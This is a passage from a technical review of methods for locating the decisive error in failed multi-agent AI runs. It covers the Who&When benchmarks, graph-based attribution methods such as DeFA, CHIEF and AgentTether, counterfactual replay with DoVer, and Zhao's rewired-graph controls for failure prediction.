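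When a corrected run is left to unfold, there may be no decisive step. If two independent mistakes are each enough to ruin a run, correcting one leaves the other in place. Such runs may be common in Banking, where most failed runs violated more than one required action. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the mistake whose correction reduces the failure most. This method identifies a mistake in every failed run, but it requires choosing how to measure partial failure.

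### Who&When

Who&When, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, has two parts. The algorithm-generated part contains 126 runs of 5 to 10 steps. A program called CaptainAgent assembled a different team of agents for the question in each run. The hand-crafted part contains 58 runs by Magentic-One, a system with five specialised agents. Those runs have a median of 32 steps and a maximum of 130. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks for general assistants that search the web and work with files.

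The annotators discussed each uncertain case until they agreed, and then checked one another's labels. They did not rerun the systems with the mistake corrected, so the labels record what experts believed a correction would have achieved.

Zhang and colleagues tried three simple ways of finding the decisive error with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. It identified the agent most accurately when it read the whole log (53.5% on average) and the step most accurately when it read one step at a time (14.2%). These averages give equal weight to the two parts of the benchmark, and to tests with and without the correct answer to the question.

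Random guessing found 19.1% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-generated runs because those runs are short. GPT-4o found fewer when it read the whole log. On the longest hand-crafted runs, all three approaches found close to 0% of them. Reading the whole log was more useful for finding roughly where a mistake happened, since 43.1% of the answers on the hand-crafted runs fell within five steps of the labelled step.

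These results date from 2025, and newer models do considerably better with some of the same prompts. In *DeFA* (October 2026), Qwen3.8-Max found the exact step in 37.5% of all 184 runs when it repeatedly halved the log, but still in only 15.8% when it read the whole log at once.

### Scoring steps by how unusual they are

Expert labels are expensive, so Zhao and colleagues designed AgentTether to begin its search without them. Two detectors score how unusual each step is.

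One is a graph transformer, a neural network that represents each node as numbers computed from its own data and data from other nodes in the graph. Zhao and colleagues trained AgentTether's network on 21,143 successful runs to rebuild hidden fields of a step from the rest of the graph, and also to rebuild the edges. It learns to predict what usually happens in a successful run, so a step that it rebuilds badly is probably unusual. For example, if deposits nearly always post in the training runs, the network should predict a successful status for `deposit_check` and give the failed call a high score.

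The other detector is an Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers. AgentTether applies it to 25 features of the current run. The method repeatedly picks a feature and a threshold at random and splits the data there, until each item is alone. An outlier tends to end up alone after only a few splits. If E[h(x)] is the average number of splits for item x over many random trees, and c(n) is the number to expect among n ordinary items, the usual score is

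s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)).

A score near 1 indicates an outlier, and a score around 0.5 or below is ordinary.

An Isolation Forest can miss a repeated mistake because similar steps are hard to separate from one another. In the simplified cheque run, two of the four steps are the same malformed call, so neither would stand out much. The graph transformer avoids this problem by comparing the run with earlier successful runs, but there may be few of those in a new domain such as Banking, where most first attempts failed.

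AgentTether keeps every step that either detector flags, so it doesn't miss a fault that only one of them caught, but it also keeps the false alarms of both. It then prunes the material to a packet of evidence, which a language model called the analyst reads to diagnose the fault. The packet is much shorter than the full trace, which should help because models are bad at locating errors in long logs, but the analyst may be unable to recognise a fault if the pruning removed the evidence for it.

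An analyst is necessary because the detectors find anomalies, and an anomaly may have nothing to do with the failure. For example, a sound but rare way around a problem will look unusual. Both detectors can also miss a real error, such as when an agent enters a valid number for the wrong account, if the step looks normal.

### Ranking steps backward from the failure

Wang's AgentTrace starts at the step where the failure appeared and follows the edges backward, up to ten links. Every step it reaches becomes a candidate. The graphs have 10.8 nodes on average, so this search rules out few of the earlier steps, and most of the work falls to the ranking. Each candidate receives a weighted score:

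score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence.

The position score measures where a step lies in the run and how far it is from the failure. The structure score counts the step's links and the later steps that depend on it. The content score is based on words such as "error" and "maybe", the flow score on changes of agent, and the confidence score on hedged language. Wang chose the weights for these scores by trying combinations on 50 separate scenarios. The search for the faulty step does not use a language model.

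On 550 synthetic scenarios, AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases, while GPT-4 reading the full trace found it in 68.5%. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per trace and GPT-4 took 8.3. In almost half of its mistakes, GPT-4 named the step where the failure appeared instead of the step that caused it. But Wang used a GPT-4 version from June 2023, so the comparison is only weak evidence about current models.

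One advantage of these labels over those of Who&When is that Wang inserted each bug at a known step and checked that removing it prevented the failure. But Wang put 60% of the bugs in steps 2 or 3 and only 10% in step 7 or later, which made their locations predictable. Position features alone found 87.3% of the causes, compared with 34.5% for structure features alone. Wang argues that early planning decisions in deployed systems do shape everything after them. That is plausible, but the scenarios can't support the argument, because Wang chose how often the bugs would be early.

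The published formula also doesn't explain the strength of the position score. It averages a step's distance from the start with its distance from the end, which add up to the same total for every step. The other two position features, distance from the failure and depth in the graph, cancel in the same way if the graph is a simple chain, so every candidate would get the same position score. Wang's graphs aren't perfect chains, but most of their edges are sequential, so the software may calculate the score differently from the formula.

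AgentTrace failed to rank the true cause first in 28 scenarios. In 12 of these, more than one step was a plausible cause, as when a wrong search query was followed by an overly strict filter. Each scenario has only one official cause, but real failures often have several.

### Reasoning over a graph with DeFA

DeFA has a language model judge where a run went wrong, and uses graphs to organise what the model reads. It first shortens oversized steps and divides a long run into segments. The model examines each segment in full alongside summaries of all the others, so it can check the details of a step and still learn whether later steps used, corrected or abandoned the result.

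After DeFA links the steps by their dependencies, the model checks every step in each segment and lists those that may have violated the task. For each one, it records what the step did and how that might have contributed to the failure. The list is deliberately broad and may include both an original mistake and its consequences.

DeFA then draws a second graph, the failure propagation graph. For each suspicious step, the model looks for the source of the problem and for later steps that continued, amplified or corrected it. It can reuse edges from the dependency graph or add new ones, and for each edge it explains what passed between the steps and how that affected the outcome. The model adds any new steps it finds this way to the list of candidates, so the list can include a cause that the model had not flagged at first.

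In the final stage, the model compares the candidates by assessing whether the agent could have acted correctly at each point and whether the run would then have succeeded from the corrected state. This assessment is a prediction, because DeFA never carries out the correction.

In one Who&When run, for example, the task was to count the films that appear in two top-ten rankings. In step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table that placed *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. In step 16, another agent compared the rankings but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. The answer given in step 19 was five films instead of six. The propagation graph links steps 12, 16 and 19. Because the table in step 12 was correct and the comparison in step 16 was not, DeFA identified step 16 as the error, as the annotators had.

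With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the labelled step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs. That step was among the final candidates in 83.2% of the runs. DeFA therefore missed it before the final comparison in about 17% of the runs and chose the wrong candidate in another 30%, so choosing among the candidates is the larger problem.

The propagation graph seems to help with that choice. When the developers removed its edges and the explanations attached to them but kept the same candidates, accuracy fell to 40.2%. Without either graph, it was 36.4%. Because they removed the edges and explanations together, some of the benefit may come from having the model write out its reasoning.

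DeFA is still much less accurate on long runs. It found 45.8% of the decisive steps in runs of 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% in runs of 33 to 130. It also made more model calls, averaging 8.7 per run compared with 6.9 for ErrorProbe, the most accurate of the other methods using the same model.

The developers also tested DeFA's diagnoses in Trace2Skill, an existing system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. When DeFA took over the analysis of failed runs, accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points across four settings. This is evidence that the diagnoses contain useful lessons, though a lesson can be useful even if the diagnosis names the wrong step.

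### CHIEF's search through subtasks

A run has only one check, on its final outcome, so Wang and colleagues designed CHIEF to add intermediate checks. For each subtask, a language model writes a "virtual oracle" that states the goal, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the evidence to check, and the criteria for success. In the cheque run, an oracle for the deposit might require the account number and the amount beforehand, and a confirmation from the bank afterward.

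CHIEF goes through the subtasks from last to first and keeps those that fall short of their oracles. Within each of these, it looks for agents whose behaviour conflicts with the oracle, and then for the steps that deviate. The model therefore doesn't have to judge every step in the run.

CHIEF next tries to separate causes from consequences. If a suspicious step received sound inputs and still produced a wrong result, CHIEF attributes the failure to that step. Otherwise, it traces the bad data back to the step where the corruption began. In a loop, the planning agent is responsible if it keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors. If the planner changes its approach and the agent carrying out the work still fails, that agent is responsible.

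Finally, CHIEF filters out errors that the system corrected by itself, which are those where a later step satisfies the oracle again. In the example of the misread balance, it would drop step 3 because the agent reread the balance in step 5. The filter can wrongly drop an error if the oracle's criteria are incomplete. For example, an agent that closes the wrong account and then opens a replacement may meet the criterion that the customer has an account, even if the original account's history is gone.

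Using DeepSeek-V3.2 and given the correct answer to each question, CHIEF found the exact step in 29.3% of the hand-crafted runs and 52.0% of the algorithm-generated ones. Without the answers, its accuracy stayed the same on the hand-crafted runs and fell to 45.6% on the algorithm-generated ones. When it used the graph without oracles or the later attribution rules, its accuracy on the hand-crafted runs dropped to 19.0%. It then named the responsible agent in 37.9% of those runs, compared with 50.0% when the same model read the whole log.

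The worked examples that CHIEF uses to identify subtasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same benchmarks that supplied the Who&When questions. Wang and colleagues excluded the question being analyzed from the examples, but the rest still fit this type of task unusually well. A bank using CHIEF might have to write its own examples.

### Following an error through the run

EMFA, the method of Liao and colleagues, searches in both directions. It first describes success from the task alone, so that the failed run can't influence the standard. It then finds the step that gave the final answer and traces the answer's information backward through the graph. A language model then reads the collected steps in chronological order and marks where a deviation begins and where later steps pass it on, change it or correct it.

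A separate search looks for loops, because an agent can repeat a useless action without passing false information to any later step. Each search contributes at most two candidates. The model then judges which repair would have made the run succeed, using rules for assigning blame, such as when the author of a plan is at fault instead of the agent that carried it out. Removing the loop search reduced exact-step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs from 50.0% to 33.3%.

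DCFA begins with a list of small deviations and links an earlier step to a later one only if a language model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model then uses this graph to propose a decisive error, and DCFA examines the earlier and later steps linked to it.

To score step i, DCFA has a model write corrected versions of the first i steps, keep the original steps after them, and simulate the final answer. S(i) is the similarity in meaning between the simulated answer and the target answer, and the contribution of step i is

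ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1).

DCFA uses this to measure partial failure, but the measure is crude because "$25" and "$52" may be similar as text even though only one is the right amount for the cheque.

In a Who&When run about a missing character in a program, a browsing agent returned incomplete definitions in step 8, and the coordinating agent passed them on in step 9. In step 12, another agent invented a solution from the incomplete material. The DCFA paper reports that correcting step 8 or 9 would have reduced the failure without removing it, so DCFA selected step 12. However, the agents never reran the task with these corrections. A model simulated the corrected runs, and its simulations may be wrong.

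### Results from 2026

Who&When Pro is a 2026 successor to the original benchmark, and its developers deliberately inserted the errors in its runs. The DeFA experiments used 300 of its text-only runs, from eight agent frameworks. The table below gives accuracy in percent. The FALAT results come from the comparison by Liao and colleagues, who took published figures for some methods and reproduced others with GPT-4o.

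| Method | Runs | Model | Correct answer shown? | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | Who&When, both parts pooled | GLM-5.2 | Not stated; listed inputs are task and trace | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| DeFA | Who&When, both parts pooled | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not stated | 68.5 | 48.9 |
| DeFA | Who&When, both parts pooled | Qwen3.8-Max | Not stated | 70.7 | 50.0 |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, text | GLM-5.2 | Not stated | 85.4 | 80.3 |
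| DeFA | Who&When Pro, text | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not stated | 79.8 | 76.3 |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, text | Qwen3.8-Max | Not stated | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| CHIEF | Who&When, hand-crafted | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF | Who&When, hand-crafted | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF | Who&When, algorithm-generated | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| CHIEF | Who&When, algorithm-generated | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 68.8 | 45.6 |
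| EMFA | Who&When, hand-crafted | GPT-4o | No | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| EMFA | Who&When, algorithm-generated | GPT-4o | No | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| DCFA | Who&When, hand-crafted | Range over six models | Unclear | Not reported | 15.5–24.1 |
| DCFA | Who&When, algorithm-generated | Range over six models | Unclear | Not reported | 37.3–53.2 |
| FALAT | Who&When, hand-crafted | Not stated in the comparison | No | 73.0 | 29.1 |
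| FALAT | Who&When, algorithm-generated | Not stated in the comparison | No | 59.7 | 38.0 |

The rows don't form a ranking. Pooling the runs is enough to change the numbers considerably, because more than two thirds of the Who&When runs are algorithm-generated and short. When CHIEF isn't given the correct answer, it scores 45.6% on those runs and 29.3% on the rest, which would be about 40% for the pooled runs.

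Results also depend on the model. Liao and colleagues present EMFA as an improvement over CHIEF, but they compare EMFA running on GPT-4o with CHIEF's published results on DeepSeek-V3.2. With each of the three other models they tried, EMFA scored between 39.7% and 40.5% on the algorithm-generated runs, below CHIEF's 45.6%. On the hand-crafted runs, EMFA leads by two of 58 cases, and a result near 33% on so few runs has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

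It is unclear which answer DCFA uses as the target in its scoring. Wang and colleagues call the target the ground-truth outcome, but their symbol for it is the one their problem definition uses for the failed system's own output. If DCFA did receive the correct answer, its results are little evidence of how well it would work in ordinary use, where nobody has that answer.

The comparison in the DeFA experiments is fair because all eight methods used the same models. On Who&When, DeFA named the exact step 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points more often than the best competitor. The competitors included CockpitHAT and the three simple approaches from 2025, but not CHIEF, EMFA, DCFA or FALAT.

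DeFA's advantage shrinks if an approximate location is enough. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it came within three steps of the labelled step in 69.0% of the Who&When runs, while the same model reading the whole log at once did so in 72.8%. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps may therefore gain little from the graph, but software that has to restart or correct a run at a specific step needs the exact location.

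All methods did much better on Who&When Pro. Even reading the whole log at once found the exact step in 68.3% to 71.7% of runs. One likely reason is that inserted errors stand out more than errors agents make naturally. The benchmark also accepts several answers for some runs. Identifying the kind of error was harder than locating it. DeFA named the right category in only 34.0% to 41.0% of runs.

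### Drawing the errors instead of the steps

When several mistakes in a run reinforce one another, a single decisive error describes the run poorly. CEG-Agent, by Yang and colleagues, therefore builds a causal error graph that can include all the mistakes. The graph has four types of node: events, anomalies, errors and failures. An event node contains the reasoning, action and observation of one step. An error node records how the error arose and whether it is a root error, a consequence of another error, or an amplification of one.

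Five types of edge connect these nodes. One gives the order of events, and another attaches an error or anomaly to the event where it occurred. The remaining types state that one error causes another, that it amplifies another, or that it contributes to a failure. A language model builds the graph piece by piece with a set of specialised tools, and another tool checks it against four rules:

- Every edge must connect types of node that the scheme permits it to connect.
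- Every error must be attached to an event in the trace.
- Every error must have a causal path to a failure.
- An anomaly must not duplicate an error.

These rules keep the graph well formed, but a false causal edge can satisfy all of them. Requiring a path to a failure may even encourage false edges, because the model must either find a path from a suspected error or discard the error.

CEG-Agent also gives each error a repair value of high, medium or low, based on whether fixing that error alone would prevent or substantially reduce the main failure. A developer can use this value to decide what to fix first. An error with a high value resembles a decisive error, but it need not be the earliest one, and the run may still fail after it is fixed. Like the judgements in DeFA and EMFA, the value is a model's estimate, made without a new run.

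Yang and colleagues tested the system on CEG-Bench, their benchmark of 100 failed runs, each with a graph. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drafted each graph and revised it after reading a report from a separate diagnostic program. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then took turns challenging and correcting the graph. The benchmark includes only runs on which both finally agreed, so it leaves out the cases these agents found most contentious.

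The agents' graphs had an overall similarity of 71.5 out of 100 to the human experts' graphs of the same runs, which Yang and colleagues describe as strong agreement. With the agents' graphs as the reference, CEG-Agent scored an average of 9.0 points higher than competitors including Claude Code and Codex when differences in wording were allowed, and 4.9 points higher when the structure had to match exactly. Claude Code and Codex had also produced the reference graphs, with far more time for revision, so scores on CEG-Bench partly measure how closely a system reproduces their shared judgement.

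## Testing whether the diagnosis is right and whether the graph helped

Most methods for locating a fault predict that the run would have succeeded if one step had gone differently. The expert labels in Who&When are predictions too. Researchers can test such a prediction by changing the step and running the agent again. They also need to test whether the graph contributed to the diagnosis, because the method's accuracy may come from something simpler, such as the number of steps in the run.

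### Replaying a run from the suspected step

In a counterfactual replay, an engineer changes one step of a failed run and reruns it from there to see whether the outcome changes. For the $25 cheque, the engineer would restore the conversation and the bank's database to their state just before step 2, add the amount to the `deposit_check` call, and let the agent continue. If the account then closes, the missing amount probably caused the failure.

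In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automate this procedure for systems with several agents. They turned to replay partly because they doubted the existing labels. They reviewed the 29 Who&When runs on GAIA questions and found the labelled step uncertain in 14. In 9 of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own possible mistake. In 5, two agents shared the blame, and in 7, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the other 15 runs but in only 7% of the uncertain ones, so low scores on Who&When may partly reflect uncertain labels.

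DoVer works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the failed run into segments, each of which begins when the agents make a new plan.
2. For each segment, the model states a hypothesis that names the suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
3. The model turns the hypothesis into an edit. This is either a revised plan or a clearer instruction from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others.
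4. The software restores the saved state before the suspected step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

The logs published with Who&When contain only the agents' messages, which aren't enough to restore a run, so Ma and colleagues ran the tasks again and saved the full state at every step. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote the diagnoses, and GPT-5 judged the results of the replays.

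A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of its three replays succeed. Otherwise, the verdict depends on whether the agents followed the edit and on the change in the number of milestones they reached. A model extracts at most five milestones from a human-written solution. If at least two replays follow the edit and gain about one milestone, the hypothesis is partially validated. If at least two follow the edit without gaining that much, it is refuted. All other cases are inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't carry out the edit.

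| Source of the failed runs | Hypotheses | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When tasks from GAIA | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Ma and colleagues report that DoVer validated or refuted 30 to 60% of the hypotheses, depending on the set. Over all three sets, it did so for 95 of 234, or 41%. Their conclusion that it settles most hypotheses is true only of the easiest tasks.

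One of DoVer's refuted hypotheses, for a question about a train's scheduled arrival, was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened that file. When the edit told it to open the file, it did so, and the run still failed. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the same agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page, so the replay couldn't test whether the diagnosis was right. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks whose hypotheses had been inconclusive.

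The replays succeeded 17.6% of the time on each of the two Who&When sets and 27.5% of the time on the easier GAIA tasks. On GSMPlus, a collection of maths problems, they succeeded 49.0% of the time with a different agent framework. Ma and colleagues describe the GSMPlus result as recovering 49% of failed "trials", their word for segments. This isn't the share of failed tasks that DoVer repaired, because a task with several segments counts several times and DoVer produced an edit for only 141 of the 214 failed tasks. Ma and colleagues also didn't classify the GSMPlus hypotheses, so the 49% doesn't show how many diagnoses were right.

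### Why one successful replay proves little

Agents' runs vary, so a replay can succeed by chance. In the AgentTether experiments, 23 of 26 failed Retail tasks and 22 of 83 failed Banking tasks succeeded within three blind retries, which gave the agent no information about the earlier failure. If every failed task in a domain had the same chance of succeeding on each retry, that chance would be about 51% in Retail and 10% in Banking.

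Repeating the replay helps, but how much depends on this background rate. If an unedited replay succeeds with probability p, a useless edit passes DoVer's two-of-three rule with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

A useless edit would pass about half the time at the Retail rate and about 3% of the time at the Banking rate, so the same rule is almost worthless in Retail but fairly strict in Banking. The background rate for DoVer's tasks is unknown, because Ma and colleagues don't include unedited replays from the suspected step in their main experiments.

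The DoVer paper compares its method with two methods of self-correction. In one, the model criticises the finished run and revises the answer. In the other, the agents receive the criticism and work for one more round. Neither method rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, so corrections at the end of a run seem to do little on these tasks. But neither method repeats the work from the suspected step onward, so the comparison doesn't measure how often an ordinary replay would have succeeded.

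To measure this directly, the researcher restores the same saved state many times, inserts the edit in half of the replays, and compares their success rate with that of the unedited controls. Three replays on each side are too few. Even if all three edited replays succeed and all three unedited ones fail, three successes among six replays would all fall on the edited side one time in twenty if the edit did nothing. With ten replays on each side, seven successes against two is somewhat stronger evidence, since a useless edit would do at least that well about 3.5% of the time. But a developer who tests a hundred hypotheses at that standard should still expect a few false confirmations.

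A successful replay shows that a correction at that step was enough to save the run, but not that the original step caused the failure. In the cheque run, for example, a correction at step 4 would probably work, although the decisive error is in step 2. To show that a step is the earliest decisive one, researchers also have to correct the suspicious steps before it and see whether the run still fails. An edit that gives away part of the answer might work at almost any step. To help rule this out, researchers could replay the run with a neutral message at the same step, or with the same correction at a different step.

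A failed replay is also ambiguous, because the diagnosis may be wrong, the edit may be poorly written, or a second, later mistake may cause a failure by itself. DoVer checks whether the agents followed the edit, which removes some of this ambiguity, but a language model makes the check and can be wrong.

All these replays need a copy of the agent's environment that researchers can restore. A bank, for example, would need a realistic test system, and differences between it and the real system could change the result.

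### Testing links between errors

Hou and colleagues apply replay to the links in a graph instead of to single steps. The nodes in their system, EDGE, are categories of error. To propose a link from category A to category B, the software takes the traces that contain both and calculates how often A came first. It also calculates how much more common B is in traces that contain A:

P(B | A) − P(B | no A).

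If both numbers are high enough, the link becomes a candidate. A statistical procedure then removes links that other links already explain, such as a link from A to C that exists only because A leads to B and B leads to C.

To test a candidate link from error A to error B, a language model rewrites the step that contains A, and the agent's reasoning continues from there with every tool result kept the same. One model checks that A is gone, and another checks whether B still appears. The estimated effect of A on B is the average drop in B. If all ten original runs contain B and it disappears from six of the repaired ones, the effect is 0.6. EDGE keeps the link if the effect exceeds a threshold.

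Holding tool results fixed removes one source of random variation, but it also hides any effect that works through a tool. In the cheque run, the repaired call would include the amount, but the agent would still receive the old error message. The account would stay open, so we would wrongly conclude that the missing amount was harmless. Hou and colleagues therefore call the result a direct effect along the agent's reasoning path.

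They also attribute any change in error B to the repair, because the tool results can't change. But the model's output can vary between attempts, and the formula compares the original run with the repaired one without including a rerun that lacks the repair. If B often disappears by chance, the link from A will look stronger than it is.

EDGE uses the graph to help a language model find errors. The model first lists the errors it finds, then gets a second prompt to check for other categories that the graph links to them. With GPT-oss-120B, this raised the F1 score for naming error categories, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, from 25.8 to 37.2 on TRAIL's research traces and from 17.8 to 27.2 on MAST. Some of the gain may come from prompting the model a second time. EDGE also builds the graph from all the annotated traces, including those in the test, so the graph contains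 general patterns from the test labels.

As Zhao notes in GRADE, Hou and colleagues compare their validated graph with a random graph that has the same number of edges. This control is useful because the model gets a similar amount of guidance from either graph. It can't rule out that the test labels helped, though, because only the real graph contains their patterns. A random graph may also spread its edges more evenly than the real one, where a few categories may have most of the links.

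### How close AgentTether gets to the first violation

Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether's localization on the 78 failed Banking runs in which the agent violated a required action. The region that its detectors flagged contained the first violated action in 56 runs, or 72%. They don't give the size of the region, though. If it covers 10% of a run, this result is very informative, but if it covers 70%, a region chosen at random would do about as well.

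Zhao and colleagues also measured the distance from the first violation to the step with the highest anomaly score. The median distance was 5.5 steps for AgentTether, 6.0 for a recency rule, which works backward from the end of the run, and 10.0 for a frequency rule, which picks the area with the most errors. AgentTether is clearly better than the frequency rule but only half a step better than the recency rule, and they report no margin of error. They argue that the test is conservative because the graph may identify an earlier mistake that led to the first violation. That may be true in some runs, but telling such a mistake from a false alarm would require a replay.

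The test covers only the detectors. An analyst model then reads the evidence and names a turning point, which may be closer to the first violation or further from it. The test also doesn't isolate the contribution of the dependency edges. When Zhao and colleagues removed the graph transformer, far fewer repairs succeeded, but that network contains knowledge from thousands of successful runs as well as the structure of the graph. Randomly rewiring the dependency edges while keeping the same detectors would show how much the edges matter.

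### GRADE's test of dependency edges

Zhao ran this kind of control for a related task, predicting whether a whole run failed. He used 3,114 runs from the six collections with observed dependency edges. Two collections contain customer-service runs from τ-bench and τ²-bench, three contain software-repair runs from SWE-agent, SWE-Gym and OpenHands, and one contains web-browsing runs.

Long runs often fail more than short ones, or less, so a predictor may do well just by counting steps. Zhao's baseline is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that uses four counts: steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. He then added four features of the dependency edges. For a run of n steps, they are:

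- Density is the number of dependency edges divided by n.
- Depth is the number of edges in the longest chain of dependencies, divided by n.
- Blast is the largest number of later steps that rely directly on one step, divided by n.
- Audit is the largest number of earlier steps that one step relies on, divided by n.

The simplified cheque run has four steps and three observed dependency edges, each from the account lookup to a later call. Its density is 3/4, its depth 1/4, its blast 3/4 and its audit 1/4. These features describe only the shape of the graph, not what the agent did.

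Adding the dependency features to the four counts raised ROC-AUC in three collections, by 0.046 for τ-bench, 0.085 for SWE-agent and 0.142 for SWE-Gym. It lowered ROC-AUC slightly in the other three.

Each of the three gains weakened under further checks. The SWE-agent collection has 600 runs of only 35 tasks, so a model can learn which tasks are hard and do well on other runs of the same tasks. When Zhao kept all runs of a task together in either the training or the test data, the gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011. The SWE-Gym gain fell from 0.142 to −0.006 when he added 1/n and the logarithm of n to the baseline alongside n. The features had apparently helped the model fit a curved relationship between run length and failure.

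The τ-bench gain was the most robust. It remained against the more flexible baseline, and fell to 0.028 when runs of the same task were kept together. But Zhao estimated that it could range from −0.005 to 0.100 with a different sample of tasks, so even this gain might be zero.

### The rewired control

Even if a graph predicts failure better than run length does, the improvement might not depend on which steps its edges connect. To test this, Zhao made control graphs by rewiring whole runs, keeping the number of dependencies at each step but choosing the earlier steps at random. For example, if step 9 used the results of steps 2 and 5, a control graph might wrongly connect it to steps 1 and 7 instead. If the real edges contain useful information about where a step got its inputs, they should predict failure better than the rewired ones.

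He recorded two predictions before running the test. The first was that the real edges would beat the rewired ones. The second was that they would beat a simple chain, which links each step only to the one before it, by more than 0.02 in most collections. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each version, all of which include the four counts.

| Collection | Runs | Counts only | With real edges | With rewired edges | With simple chain |
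|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 660 | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
| SWE-agent | 600 | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| SWE-Gym | 376 | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.827 |
| OpenHands | 600 | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| τ²-bench | 278 | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| Web browsing | 600 | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

Both predictions failed. On average, the real edges scored 0.0003 lower than the rewired ones. The real edges did best on τ-bench, where they led by 0.011, but about 9% of the random rewirings matched or beat them there. With six collections tested, that is weak evidence that the real edges help. The real edges beat the chain by more than 0.02 in only two collections, and the chain did better in three.

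The chain succeeds on SWE-Gym even though anyone can draw it without reading the log. Its features depend only on the number of steps, so they give the model another way to use run length.

### When a graph only restates run length

The same problem affects graphs drawn under the full-history assumption, by which every step used all earlier steps. Take a run of n = 20 steps. Step 2 has one dependency, step 3 has two, and so on up to step 20, which has 19. The total is

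1 + 2 + … + 19 = 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 edges.

The density is 190/20 = 9.5. The longest chain has 19 edges, 19 later steps rely on the first step, and the last step relies on 19 earlier ones, so depth, blast and audit are all 19/20 = 0.95. Every 20-step run gets these same four numbers, even if the agent closed the wrong account.

Zhao replaced the real edges with full-history edges in all six collections. In five, the resulting features did not improve on the counts. On SWE-Gym they reached 0.828, better than the features from the real edges, because they let the model use 1/n in addition to n.

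A sparse graph can have the same weakness. In a 20-step run, the chain has only 19 edges, or 10% of the full-history number, but the run's length still determines its features. Zhao therefore recommends reporting the ratio of a graph's edges to the full-history number, but only as a warning sign. A ratio of 1 means that the edges add no information beyond run length, but a low ratio doesn't rule this out.

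### Predicting failures in a new collection

A developer may want to train a failure detector on existing runs and use it on a new kind of agent. To simulate this, Zhao trained the model on five collections at a time and tested it on the sixth. With run length as its only input, the model scored below chance on SWE-Gym (ROC-AUC 0.359) and τ-bench (0.436), so it tended to give successful runs higher failure scores than failed ones. In these two collections, the relationship between length and failure seems to be the reverse of that in the training data.

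With the dependency features added, the model scored above chance on all six collections, including 0.590 on SWE-Gym and 0.553 on τ-bench. But the extra features lowered ROC-AUC from 0.766 to 0.643 on the web-browsing runs, where length worked well.

The real edges also did better against the rewired ones here, with an average lead of 0.028. Most of the lead came from SWE-Gym, where they scored 0.590 against 0.481. But the training data for that test still included the other two software-repair collections. When Zhao removed those too, the real edges scored 0.343 and the rewired ones 0.379, both well below chance. The real edges had no reliable advantage on any other collection once he removed its related collections from the training data. Removing them also left less training data, so this test can't separate the effect of a smaller training set from that of an unfamiliar type of task.

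The results also depend on the statistical model. With a more flexible model that can fit curves, the counts and dependency features together fell below chance on three of the six collections.

### What the failed predictions leave open

Zhao leaves open the possibility that it matters which steps the edges connect. Two of his four features, density and audit, depend only on how many earlier steps each step uses, so the rewiring can't change them. Only depth and blast could have shown a difference. His linking rules are also imperfect, especially for τ-bench, so some of the "real" edges may be little better than random ones.

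Other models may also get more from the edges than a logistic regression can. In an additional experiment, Zhao trained neural networks to read the graphs directly. On τ-bench, a network that distinguishes types of edge gained 0.031 from the real dependencies and lost 0.015 with rewired ones. Across two networks and six collections, the real edges did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the control was weaker in this experiment, because it kept the total number of edges but not the number at each step.

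Predicting that a run failed is also a different task from finding the step at fault. A developer who follows an edge from a wrong account number back to the lookup that produced it uses the content of both steps, which Zhao's features leave out. None of his six collections labels the faulty step, so he couldn't test whether real edges help find it. DeFA found fewer of the labelled steps without the edges and explanations in its propagation graph, so a graph may be more useful for finding the faulty step than for predicting failure. But this result only compares having the graph with having none. To test whether it matters which steps are linked, the model could next be given equally detailed text with the wrong steps linked.

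### RUPA's contrary result

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026; a different Ma from DoVer's) did find, in *From Sequence to Structure*, that their graph beat a random one. Their system, RUPA, predicts whether a run will fail by estimating how uncertain the agent is at each step. For text the model writes, the estimate comes from the probabilities the model gave to possible words, and for a tool result, it comes from signs such as an error or an empty reply. RUPA then adds uncertainty from earlier steps linked to the current one.

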